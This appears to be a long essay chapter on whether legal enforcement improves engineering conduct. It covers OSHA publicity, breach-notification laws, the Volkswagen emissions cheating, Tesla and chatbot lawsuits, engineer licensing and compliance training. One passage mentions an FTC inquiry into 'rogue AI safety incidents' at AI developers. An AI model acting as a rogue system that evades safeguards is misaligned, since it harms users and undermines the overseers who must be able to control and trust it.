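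In 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to send a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever a penalty reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2017), an early draft of a paper published in 2020, used this cutoff as a natural experiment. Where the cutoff is $40,000, factories fined $39,000 and $41,000 have probably behaved much alike and owe similar fines, but only the second is the subject of a press release. OSHA had not made the cutoff public. Any difference in what neighbouring workplaces did next should therefore come from the publicity.

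After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), one release deterred as many violations as 210 inspections. The 2017 draft gave a conservative estimate of 40 or more, so the number depends a good deal on the assumptions. Serious accidents also fell, which makes it less likely that firms just got better at hiding violations.

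Johnson found that publicity led to an improvement only where labour unions were strong. If it worked by reminding managers that inspectors exist, it should have worked everywhere. The most likely explanation is that workers used the news to demand safer conditions. The finding is discouraging for software, where few engineers belong to a union and the people a product harms may live on another continent. A press release about one company's consent screens might do little unless customers or staff had some way to penalise other companies for ignoring it.

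### The size of the penalty

Nagin's *Deterrence* refines the criminologists' finding that the chance of punishment matters more than its severity. Nagin argues that the chance of getting caught matters most in ordinary crime, and that adding years to an already long sentence seems to deter very little. But the consequence of getting caught has to be unpleasant. In one randomised trial, people who had ignored court fines often paid when they faced an imminent threat of jail, even a short stay.

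Companies may respond to enforcement differently from burglars. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 58 studies of corporate crime. Of the government measures used on their own, only regulatory policy, which includes inspections, significantly reduced offending by companies, and not in every type of study. Combinations of measures worked more consistently. However, CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that evaluates ways of preventing crime, rates laws, regulation and punishment "ineffective" against corporate crime, based on an earlier review by some of the same researchers.

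The cross-sectional studies behind that rating compared companies at one point in time. As with hospitals and lawsuits, the worst companies receive the most punishment, which can hide a deterrent effect. The evidence from random inspections and the press-release cutoff deserves more weight because it largely avoids this problem.

### Laws that make companies admit a breach

Neither of those experiments involved software. The closest research on software is about state laws that require a company to tell people when it has lost their personal data. California's law came first, in 2003, and every state had one by 2018. The states adopted these laws at different times, which gave researchers a natural experiment.

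| Study | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Romanosky and colleagues | 2002–2009 | Identity theft caused by breaches fell by 6.1% |
| Kesari | From 2000 | Reports of identity theft fell by about 10% where companies also had to notify a state regulator, but other provisions had small or harmful effects |
| Vaaler and Greenwood | 2005–2019 | No fall in breaches, and an early fall in identity theft that did not last |

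*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used victims' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In a draft, the researchers explain that disclosure laws could work in two ways. Companies might improve their security to avoid embarrassment, or customers might protect themselves after a warning, for example by freezing their credit. The fall in identity theft could come entirely from customers' precautions, without any change in what engineers did.

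Public breach counts can hide the effect of a disclosure law, because the law also makes companies reveal breaches they would once have kept quiet. Suppose companies suffer 100 breaches a year and half become public. If a law reduces the total to 90 but 50 of those become public, the public count stays at 50 and the law appears useless. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no decrease, but they relied on a public count, so their result is weaker than it looks. Researchers who compared individual firms have found that breaches fell, so it is still unclear whether these laws reduce breaches.

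*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2022) may explain some of the disagreement. Giving victims a right to sue made little difference, while requiring companies to notify a state regulator helped. Companies may take a letter to a regulator more seriously because an enforcement official will read it. Laws that covered even low-risk breaches were followed by 4% more reports of identity theft, perhaps because people stopped reading the warnings.

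### Volkswagen

In 2006 Volkswagen was developing a diesel engine for the American market and could not meet the strict US limit on nitrogen oxides with the design it wanted. According to Volkswagen's *Diesel Issue*, people in its development division chose to use software that recognised the official test's driving pattern and switched the engine to a mode that kept nitrogen oxides low. On the road it used another mode, in which emissions could reach 40 times the legal limit.

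The engineers knew this was wrong. The BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal* draws on a statement of facts that Volkswagen agreed with US prosecutors. The software came from a program written at Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, whose engineers had specified that it should "absolutely not be used" in the United States. When engineers at Volkswagen objected in late 2006, a manager decided to carry on and told the people at the meeting, in effect, "not to get caught". Engineers objected again the next year and were again overruled.

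Their objections, like Robbie Miller's warning at Uber, did not stop the people in charge. The law was clear and the possible penalties were enormous, but the manager's remark suggests that what mattered to him was the chance of being caught. That chance was low for years because regulators tested cars in laboratories, where the software made them comply with emissions limits.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. Volkswagen then gave regulators false data that pointed to a mechanical fault, according to The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen Updated Emissions Cheat in 2014, Hid It From EPA and CARB* (2016). It also improved the cheating software through an update it presented to owners as a repair. In August 2015 an employee told California officials about the software, against supervisors' instructions,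 and the company confessed the next month. US prosecutors alleged that at least 40 employees helped destroy evidence, according to paNOW's *6 VW employees indicted in emissions scandal; VW fined $4.3B*.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies. It paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Euronews (2025) puts the worldwide cost of fines and compensation at more than €33 billion. Shareholders bore most of that, but some individuals went to prison.

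| Person | Job | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| James Liang | Engineer who led diesel compliance in the United States | 40 months in prison (US, 2017) |
| Oliver Schmidt | Manager who dealt with US regulators | Seven years in prison (US, 2017) |
| Rupert Stadler | Chief executive of Audi | Suspended sentence and €1.1 million fine (Germany, 2023) |
| Jens Hadler | Head of diesel engine development, 2007–2011 | Four and a half years in prison (Germany, 2025) |
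| Hanno Jelden | Senior engineer | Two years and seven months in prison (Germany, 2025) |
| Heinz-Jakob Neusser | Head of development for the Volkswagen brand | Suspended sentence (Germany, 2025) |

The 2025 sentences followed a trial in Braunschweig that lasted almost four years (Connor, 2025, *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*). A fourth manager also received a suspended sentence (Autofile, 2025, *Convicted for emissions cheating*). The defendants could appeal. At the trial, engineers said they had warned their superiors about the legal risks, while executives said they had not known they were committing fraud (Mexico Business News, *Ex-Volkswagen Execs Sentenced for Dieselgate Fraud in Germany*). The court had suspended the case against Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's former chief executive, because of his health.

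An engineer's risk of prison depended partly on whether they worked in the United States or Germany. Liang, who worked in the United States, went to prison first. Hadler had run the department that developed the engine, and American prosecutors had charged him by January 2017, but Germany does not normally extradite its citizens to countries outside the European Union. A German court convicted him eight years later.

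Some changes at Volkswagen clearly resulted from enforcement, because its settlements required them. It had to buy back or modify most of the cars it had sold in the United States, about 590,000 of them according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. It also had to test cars on the road with portable equipment, accept an independent monitor for three years, and separate the staff who certify cars from those who develop them. The separation matters most for engineers, because certification staff no longer report to people who need the cars approved.

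Other changes are harder to attribute. The US settlements made Volkswagen invest $2 billion in electric vehicles and charging, but its much larger move into electric cars also followed tighter European limits on carbon dioxide and Tesla's success. Europe introduced on-road pollution tests in 2017, but officials had been working on them since 2011. We also don't know whether an engineer at Volkswagen who objects today is more likely to win the argument.

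### Toyota, Uber and Tesla

Toyota recalled millions of cars in 2009 and 2010 after reports of unintended acceleration. The company blamed floor mats and sticky pedals, and a federal investigation with help from NASA found no electronic cause. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury nevertheless held Toyota responsible for a crash that killed one woman and injured another, after a software expert testified that faults in the throttle code could have caused it. The jury awarded $3 million. Toyota settled before the jury could add punitive damages, and soon began settling hundreds of similar claims.

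The clearest change was a brake override, which cuts engine power when the driver presses both pedals. Toyota had announced it for new cars during the recalls, well before the verdict, so the verdict cannot have caused that decision. A separate settlement with owners extended the override to roughly three million older cars. In 2014 Toyota paid $1.2 billion to end a criminal case about misleading the public, and accepted a monitor. Prosecutors charged no individual. It is not publicly known whether Toyota rewrote its throttle software because of the Oklahoma case.

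In 2022 a jury convicted an individual, Uber's former head of security Joe Sullivan, of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony. In November 2016, ten days after Sullivan had testified to the FTC about an earlier breach, hackers told him that they had taken Uber's data. They had stolen the records of 57 million customers and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. The judge sentenced Sullivan to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

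Uber's new chief executive had already dismissed Sullivan and disclosed the breach in 2017, so the prosecution caused neither step. The FTC did impose new duties on Uber through a revised order in 2018, which requires the company to report certain breaches to the agency and keep records of its payments for reported flaws. The conviction may have made security chiefs elsewhere more careful about disclosure, but that would be hard to separate from the effect of newer disclosure rules.

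Tesla's case concerned a 2019 crash in Florida. A driver using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, dropped his phone and looked for it while the car ran through a junction. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury assigned a third of the blame to Tesla and the rest to the driver. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has said it will appeal.

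During the lawsuit, an expert for the victims recovered crash data that Tesla had said it could not find and that nobody else had obtained. Tesla had made its main change to Autopilot earlier, in December 2023, when it recalled two million cars to add warnings for inattentive drivers after an investigation by the federal road safety agency. In California, Tesla stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its marketing in early 2026 after the state threatened to suspend its licence to sell cars. The regulators told Tesla what was wrong and when to fix it, whereas a jury only decides how much a company must pay. Tesla's shareholders, rather than the engineers who designed Autopilot or the executives who approved it, would bear the penalty from the Florida verdict.

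### Social media and chatbots

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman through the design of their services, which she had used since childhood. The verdict was for $6 million (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). A New Mexico jury had ruled against Meta the day before (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). A judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

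Six million dollars is trivial for either company, but thousands of people have brought similar claims, and the first verdicts help both sides estimate what the remaining claims are worth. If 2,000 claims each had a 25% chance of winning $6 million, the expected bill would be $3 billion. That is enough for managers to ask engineers whether a feature is worth keeping.

Meta had already introduced accounts with stricter settings for teenagers in September 2024, while many of these lawsuits were pending. Legislators and parents were also pressing it to act, and no one outside the company can tell how much each influenced the decision. Since the appeal may succeed, Meta has some reason to wait before redesigning anything further.

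Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta a "terrible company" but warns against celebrating the verdicts. One concern is that nearly everything a website does with its users' posts, including ordering them, is a design choice. If every such choice can lead to a trial, a small forum might close or remove lawful posts because it cannot afford a lawyer. The verdicts concern two of the richest companies in the world, so they offer little evidence about how smaller ones would react.

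Families have also sued chatbot makers over deaths. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself, and in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle her case and several others. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused his death. More families sued the company that November.

Both companies changed their products soon after the lawsuits. OpenAI released parental controls in September 2025, and in November Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. These changes affected how people could use the products, not just the terms of service. But the companies also faced questions from regulators and bad publicity in the same months, and Character.AI mentioned both when it announced its decision. The lawsuits probably contributed, partly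 by creating the publicity, but we can't tell from the timing alone how much.

Futurism reported Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026, in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors, but these did not necessarily cause the bankruptcy. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running.

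This is close to the judgment-proof problem. An award as large as the one against Tesla would be more than seven times the winning bid, and people with injury claims are usually paid only after secured lenders. Buyers in such auctions also often acquire the business free of its old debts, so a chatbot can stay in use after the company that owed its victims money is gone.

### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

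The FTC can act before anybody wins a lawsuit. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in October that the agency had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi (2026), who broke the story for Axios in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the demands went out on 14 October. According to Curi's source, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand is over 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency also planned to question executives under oath, and Axios reported later that month that it had demanded testimony from some Anthropic executives.

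Stanciuc (2026) reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC". Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, but so far that is a prediction. The FTC is looking for possible violations of consumer protection law and has not accused either company of one, so there is no penalty yet.

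The request for marketing materials suggests how such a case might work. The FTC can act against deceptive claims, so it could pursue a company that promised more safety than it delivered, even if no law required the safety measure itself. An engineer who knows that a published claim is false would have a legal argument as well as an ethical one to take to a manager. But a cautious company could also respond by promising less.

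### Scapegoats and silence

Many people want prosecutors to charge more individuals, because a fine on a company mostly hurts shareholders who made none of the decisions. Critics reply that prosecutors charge whoever is easiest to convict. After Uber's self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, prosecutors charged the car's operator but no executive. Prosecutors charged only one Uber executive, Sullivan, over the hidden breach. Volkswagen blames a group within its development division and says its board did not know, but a company could be expected to say this whether or not it was true.

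Critics also worry that prosecutions could damage candour even more than lawsuits do, because engineers may fear that their own notes could send them to prison. Companies, too, may keep quiet about incidents if disclosing them makes a subpoena more likely. OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves published accounts of some of the incidents that worried the public.

The Volkswagen case is a partial answer to the first objection. Prosecutors began with Liang, who agreed to cooperate, and four months later they charged six people, including heads of department. Hadler, the former head of diesel development, received the longest sentence in Braunschweig. Starting with a junior person can help prosecutors reach senior ones, although here it took nearly a decade and depended on German prosecutors bringing their own case.

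Liang, Schmidt and Sullivan were prosecuted for deceiving regulators or helping to hide something from them, not for honest bugs. The employee who told California the truth about Volkswagen was not charged. Punishing concealment should encourage openness, as long as engineers can tell that the punishment was for concealment and not for an honest mistake. Many probably can't, because headlines report that a security chief was convicted after a breach and leave out the false agreements. A duty to report incidents, like California's for the largest AI developers, also helps, because a company that has to report anyway gains less by keeping quiet.

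American aviation rules make this distinction explicitly. The aviation regulator will usually not penalise pilots who break a rule by accident if they report it within ten days to a confidential programme run by NASA. The protection does not cover crimes or deliberate violations. A similar rule for software would protect an engineer who reports a fatal bug in her own code, but it would not have protected the manager who told his staff not to get caught.

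## What happens when the law requires ethics training?

Most software engineers can work for decades without anyone checking what they know about ethics. Licensing would change that by making training and good conduct a condition of doing the job. Compliance programmes reach engineers through their employers. They consist of the training, rules, reporting channels and audits a firm uses to try to keep its staff within the law, and firms adopt them partly to reduce their own legal risk.

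### How a licence binds an engineer

In the United States, each state licenses its own professional engineers. *Licensing Professional Software Engineers* (Laplante, 2014) lists the usual requirements: an accredited degree, about four years' work under a licensed engineer, two exams and evidence of good character. The first exam covers general engineering and some ethics. Canadian candidates also take exams on law and ethics, according to *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada* (Parnas, 2002).

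A licence also comes with rules of conduct. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to notify their employer or client, and any other appropriate authority, if they are overruled in a way that endangers life or property. Many state boards impose similar duties, and they can fine engineers or revoke their licences. In 1981 two walkways collapsed at a hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. Prosecutors brought no charges, but Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers responsible for the structure.

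Under a rule like NSPE's, a licensed engineer in Robbie Miller's position might have had to tell a public authority as well as email Uber's executives. But the rule would probably not have applied at Uber, because nearly all states exempt engineers who work for companies from licensing, as Knight and Leveson (2002) explain in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* Where the state has to approve a design, only the person who signs it needs a licence. In 2001 about 40% of civil engineers were licensed, but only 10% of electrical engineers.

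### Texas and the exam that few people took

Texas began licensing software engineers in June 1998 and had 44 licensees by May 2002, according to *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers* (Bagert, 2002). Bagert, who had advised the state board, credited the smooth start partly to a rule that let people with at least 12 years' experience skip the exams.

Moshe Vardi, who later argued that computing needed law more than ethics courses, opposed licensing software engineers. He and a colleague at Rice University feared that it would push universities into rigid, externally approved courses. Four years later, *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* (Kennedy and Vardi, 2002) reported that licensing had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative", and that no student had asked them about it. Their evidence came from conversations with students and graduates,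 but the finding is plausible because 44 licences could hardly have changed a whole state's software industry.

The ACM publicly opposed licensing in 1999. An ACM task force chaired by Knight and Leveson concluded unanimously that licensing engineers of safety-critical software would be neither practical nor effective. The general exam tested fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which many programmers never study. Experts had not agreed on what an engineer of safety-critical software must know, and a multiple-choice test of minimal competence could not measure it anyway. A better exam might have addressed some of these complaints. The exemption for company employees was a more basic problem because it covered nearly everyone who wrote such software.

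Supporters of licensing eventually got a software exam, which ran from 2013 to 2019. Twelve people took it the first time and six passed, according to Laplante, who chaired the committee that wrote it. Numbers stayed low, with 19 people registered for April 2018, according to NCEES, which runs the exams. IEEE-USA, which represents American members of the engineering society IEEE, blames this on the general exam that candidates had to pass first.

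Laplante wrote in 2014 that 40 states required licences for certain software engineers, but expected the rule to affect a very small percentage of the profession. Because so few engineers need a licence, the American experience shows little about how licensing would affect software engineers' conduct.

### Canada's broader definition

Canada has registered professional software engineers since 1999. Engineers Canada, the national body for the profession's regulators, counts building software as engineering if the work required a systematic, disciplined and quantifiable approach and if the software's failure could reasonably be expected to harm people, property, economic interests or the environment. Software for an insulin pump clearly qualifies. The definition, read literally, could also cover a payroll system, since a failure could cost people money.

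Enforcement has been much narrower than the definition. By 2002 Ontario had licensed about 300 engineers who specialised in software, but Parnas complained that no law made clear when a project needed one. Canada has such laws for bridges, whose design documents must carry a licensed engineer's seal. Parnas (2021), in *Software Engineering*, still thought that attempts to turn software development into an engineering discipline would fail without laws requiring a licence to develop certain kinds of software.

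Alberta's engineering regulator, APEGA, went to court to stop technology companies from calling unlicensed staff "software engineers". In November 2023 a judge ruled that these employees were not practising engineering, according to Mondaq's *Software engineer an industry norm or a professional designation*. The province then exempted the title from its licensing law. APEGA (2023) maintains that anyone who practises engineering in the technology industry still needs a licence. Engineers Canada warned that the exemption would compromise safety, as Global News reported in *Engineers Canada urges Alberta to reconsider change to rules around engineer title*. But protecting the title does little for safety if an unlicensed person can do the same work under another title.

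The regulators' approach to AI tools may prove more useful. Engineers Canada's *Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, and Data Science* (2026) says that a licensed human must take on all engineering work, even if AI could produce it unaided. It also says that this person has an ethical responsibility to verify what the tools produce. This at least makes it clear who has to check code written by AI agents.

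### A proposal to license AI engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) proposes requiring a licence to build commercial AI products, but not for academic or open-source research. A federal board with some members from outside the profession would define the work, set technical and ethical standards, and discipline engineers who ignored them. Sharma's main example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced during the COVID-19 pandemic, some within four weeks. A review of 62 models for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course found none fit for clinical use. Under Sharma's plan, basic errors in a tool for hospitals would count as malpractice.

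The plan would cover the company employees whom existing rules mostly exempt, which could give them some of the power they lack. At present, a manager can often replace an engineer who refuses unsafe work. Doing so would achieve much less if every qualified replacement risked losing a licence for the same work. However, the company might move the work abroad or divide it so that most of it fell outside the board's definition of AI engineering. The board would also have to decide whether that definition covers somebody who instructs an AI agent to train a model.

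Critics of licensing doubt that the field is ready for it. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, prefers strict liability for now and a malpractice standard later for matters that call for professional judgement. Sharma replies that the field's immaturity is a reason to professionalise, because licensing would force experts to develop standards. She points to the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, which thousands of experts spent six years preparing. AI methods could change several times in six years, so a licensing board would have to work much faster or confine itself to basics such as proper testing.

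The board might also protect engineers from competition rather than protect the public. Sharma acknowledges that some existing rules look absurd. American cosmetologists, for example, need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Boards can also punish their critics. Oregon's engineering board fined Mats Järlström $500 for practising without a licence after he challenged the formula for timing yellow traffic lights and described himself as an engineer. He sued and won. Sharma would give non-practising members as many seats as practising ones and let a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce the standards.

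Medical boards often have the opposite problem of disciplining too few people, because they lack staff and money. Sharma proposes funding the new board properly. That would depend on Congress, and she warns that technology companies have great influence over legislators.

Licensing would also expose engineers to malpractice suits, which courts have mostly refused to allow against programmers. Sharma thinks the profession's own standards would protect engineers who followed them. Knight and Leveson feared that juries and insurers would decide what counts as good engineering, and noted that premiums in some professions reached $50,000 a year.

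### Does licensing improve conduct?

Most research on licensing measures the quality of a service, not the ethics of the people who provide it. A White House report on occupational licensing (2015) reviewed 12 studies and found that stricter licensing went with better quality in only two. However, *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson and colleagues, 2020) estimated that requiring American midwives to hold a licence in the early twentieth century reduced maternal deaths by about 7%. Licensing may help most where many practitioners have had little training.

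A study of lawyers comes closer to measuring conduct. In the 1980s four US states stopped letting some law graduates practise without passing the bar exam. *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (Rozema, 2021) compares lawyers admitted before and after the change. Both groups received public sanctions for misconduct at similar rates during their first ten years of practice. After that, the lawyers who had been exempt from the exam were sanctioned slightly more often, and the gap was still modest after 20 years.

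This result is weaker than the one for investment advisers, who committed less misconduct if their exam had focused more on rules and ethics. The two studies measured different things, since all the advisers took an exam and only its content changed. The lawyers who skipped the exam had still been to law school and could still lose their licences for misconduct, so the comparison shows what an entrance exam adds to those requirements. The full effect of licensing could be larger.

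### Credit for a compliance programme

The US government has encouraged companies to train their staff since 1991, when guidelines for sentencing organisations took effect. A company convicted of a federal crime can get a smaller fine if it already had an effective compliance and ethics programme. To qualify, the company must take proper care to prevent and detect crime, and must promote a culture that encourages ethical conduct, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Effective Compliance and Ethics Program* (2010). The commission added the culture requirement in 2004, when it also made training a requirement, including for senior managers.

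The judge starts with a base fine, usually the largest of the company's gain, the victims' loss and an amount from a table. The judge then multiplies it by a number from a range set by a culpability score. The score starts at five points and rises if, for example, senior people took part in the crime. An effective programme takes off three points. Reporting the crime promptly, cooperating and accepting responsibility together take off five. With a base fine of $10 million and no other adjustments, the results are as follows.

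| What earns the company credit | Score | Range of the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | $10 million to $20 million |
| An effective programme | 2 | $4 million to $8 million |
| Prompt reporting, cooperation and acceptance of responsibility | 0 | $0.5 million to $2 million |

Reporting a crime is worth more than having a programme, but a company can only report crimes it knows about, and a good programme helps it discover them.

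Grilli, Maass and Ray (2022) report in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* that courts sentenced 4,946 organisations over 30 years and reduced the score of only 11 for having an effective programme. Nearly 90% had no programme. Grilli and colleagues suggest that the lack of one may contribute to prosecutions. But 70% of the organisations had fewer than 50 employees, and many small firms that never commit a crime have no programme either. Without knowing how many, we can't tell whether programmes prevent crime.

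The figures also leave out companies that avoided conviction. Federal prosecutors consider a company's programme when they decide whether to charge it or offer a settlement, and that decision can matter far more to a large company than a reduced fine. A Delaware court ruled in 1996 that directors have a duty to make sure their company has a system for monitoring compliance, and it cited the sentencing guidelines. These pressures helped make compliance training routine at large American companies.

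Routine training may do little against strong incentives. Before its fake-accounts scandal became public, Wells Fargo sent staff to ethics workshops and told them there not to open accounts without customers' permission. Some kept opening them because they still had sales targets to meet. Cech and Finelli found only a weak association between workplace training and conduct among engineers in general.

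### Compliance on paper

The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that companies often respond to a vague law by creating something visible, such as a policy, a complaints office or a training course. Managers and lawyers come to treat these as compliance, and eventually judges do too. A company can then win a case by pointing to its anti-discrimination policy, even if its managers ignore the policy.

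Edelman and colleagues (2011), in *When Organizations Rule*, tested the last step on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination decisions from 1965 to 1999. Judges became more likely over time to accept such structures as evidence of fair treatment without examining whether they worked. This shows a change in judges' reasoning, but not how much discrimination took place at the companies, some of which may have had policies that worked well.

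The legal scholar Ari Waldman applied the argument to privacy. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Waldman interviewed engineers, lawyers and privacy staff, and found that the commitments privacy executives described often had little influence on design. Many engineers understood privacy narrowly, as encryption or giving users notice. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), Waldman argues that privacy offices, impact assessments and training can become paperwork that protects companies more than users.

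Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011). They interviewed leading privacy officers, who described pushing their companies to do much more than the law required. Both accounts could be accurate, since a privacy officer may win arguments with other executives without influencing the engineers who decide what a product collects. But the officers had a reason to emphasise their influence, and neither set of interviews shows how common either situation is.

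Facebook's privacy programme was weaker than its assessment suggested. After an earlier privacy case, the company had to have an outside firm assess the programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC judged that it was effective from February 2015 to February 2017, even though Facebook had learned in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data.

### Training that the law encouraged

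Harassment training is one of the best-studied kinds of workplace training that spread because of the law. In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled that employers could defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the help available. Many companies already offered training, and the rulings gave others a reason to start. California later required employers with at least 50 staff to train their supervisors.

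Dobbin and Kalev (2019), in *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, examined 805 American companies over 32 years. They could not measure harassment directly, because victims often don't report it and a good programme may increase reports. They reasoned that women who suffer harassment often leave, so an effective programme should be followed by a rise in the number of women in management.

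The result depended on whom the company trained. Dobbin and Kalev reported in the Harvard Business Review in 2020 that the number of women managers fell after training for all employees, which mostly listed forbidden behaviour, and rose after training that taught managers to spot trouble and step in. For white women, the fall was more than 5% and the rise more than 6%. They think the general training backfired because it treated men as potential offenders, while the managers' training treated its trainees as people who could help.

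Many things besides harassment affect how many women a company promotes. A company might start training because it already has a problem, and then lose women because of that problem. Dobbin and Kalev compared each company with itself over time and adjusted for other changes, but they did not assign the training at random, and their data end in 2002. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that a course helps just because a court would count it in the employer's favour.

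At a software company, an annual video on forbidden uses of data would resemble the training that seemed to fail. Teaching team leaders how to respond when an engineer raises a concern would be closer to the training that seemed to work, and would address the problem Miller faced at Uber. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison in software.

### Turning an ethical worry into a legal one

Engineers who know some law can make their concerns harder to dismiss. Suppose a consent screen misleads people into sharing their data and earns a company €2 million a year. An engineer who objects only that the screen is unfair is asking the manager to give up that money for other people's benefit. If the engineer can also explain that the screen probably breaks the EU's data protection law, the manager has a financial reason to change it. For a company with annual revenue of €500 million, the maximum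 fine for a serious breach is €20 million, so a 20% chance of that fine has an expected cost of €4 million, twice what the screen earns in a year.

But relying on the law limits an engineer's argument. If the company's lawyers decide the screen is legal, the discussion may end there, even if the screen misleads people. If the chance of a fine is only 5%, the expected cost falls to €1 million and the legal argument favours keeping the screen. A manager who might once have felt uncomfortable about deceiving people may now see the screen only as a profitable risk.

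Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, provide the best-known evidence that a penalty can weaken a sense of obligation. They studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. After four weeks, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child collected more than ten minutes late.

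Over the next few weeks the number of late parents roughly doubled, while the four centres without a fine saw no such change. The fined centres dropped the penalty after week 16, but parents were still coming late just as often when the study ended four weeks later. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about imposing on the teachers, and that the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy.

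The fine was less than 1% of the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, so the result does not show that large penalties backfire. A fine of 500 shekels would probably have made most parents arrive on time. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. Parents may not have known what would happen if they kept coming late, and may have inferred from the small fine that the consequences were mild. The study covered only ten centres, and parents collecting children differ greatly from companies, which routinely weigh costs against revenue.

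Small penalties can also strengthen an obligation. Some Swiss cantons used to fine people about one franc for not voting. *Is There an Expressive Function of Law?* (Funk, 2007) found that turnout fell when cantons abolished these rules. People may have taken the fine as a sign that voting was a duty, whereas the parents in Haifa could treat theirs as a fee for picking up their children late.

Legislators know that companies may treat a fine as the price of breaking the law. When Congress reformed federal sentencing in 1984, a Senate report said that small fines for white-collar crimes could be "written off as a cost of doing business". Raising the fine helps, and so do penalties that nobody can pay to avoid, such as an order to withdraw a product or the loss of an engineer's licence.
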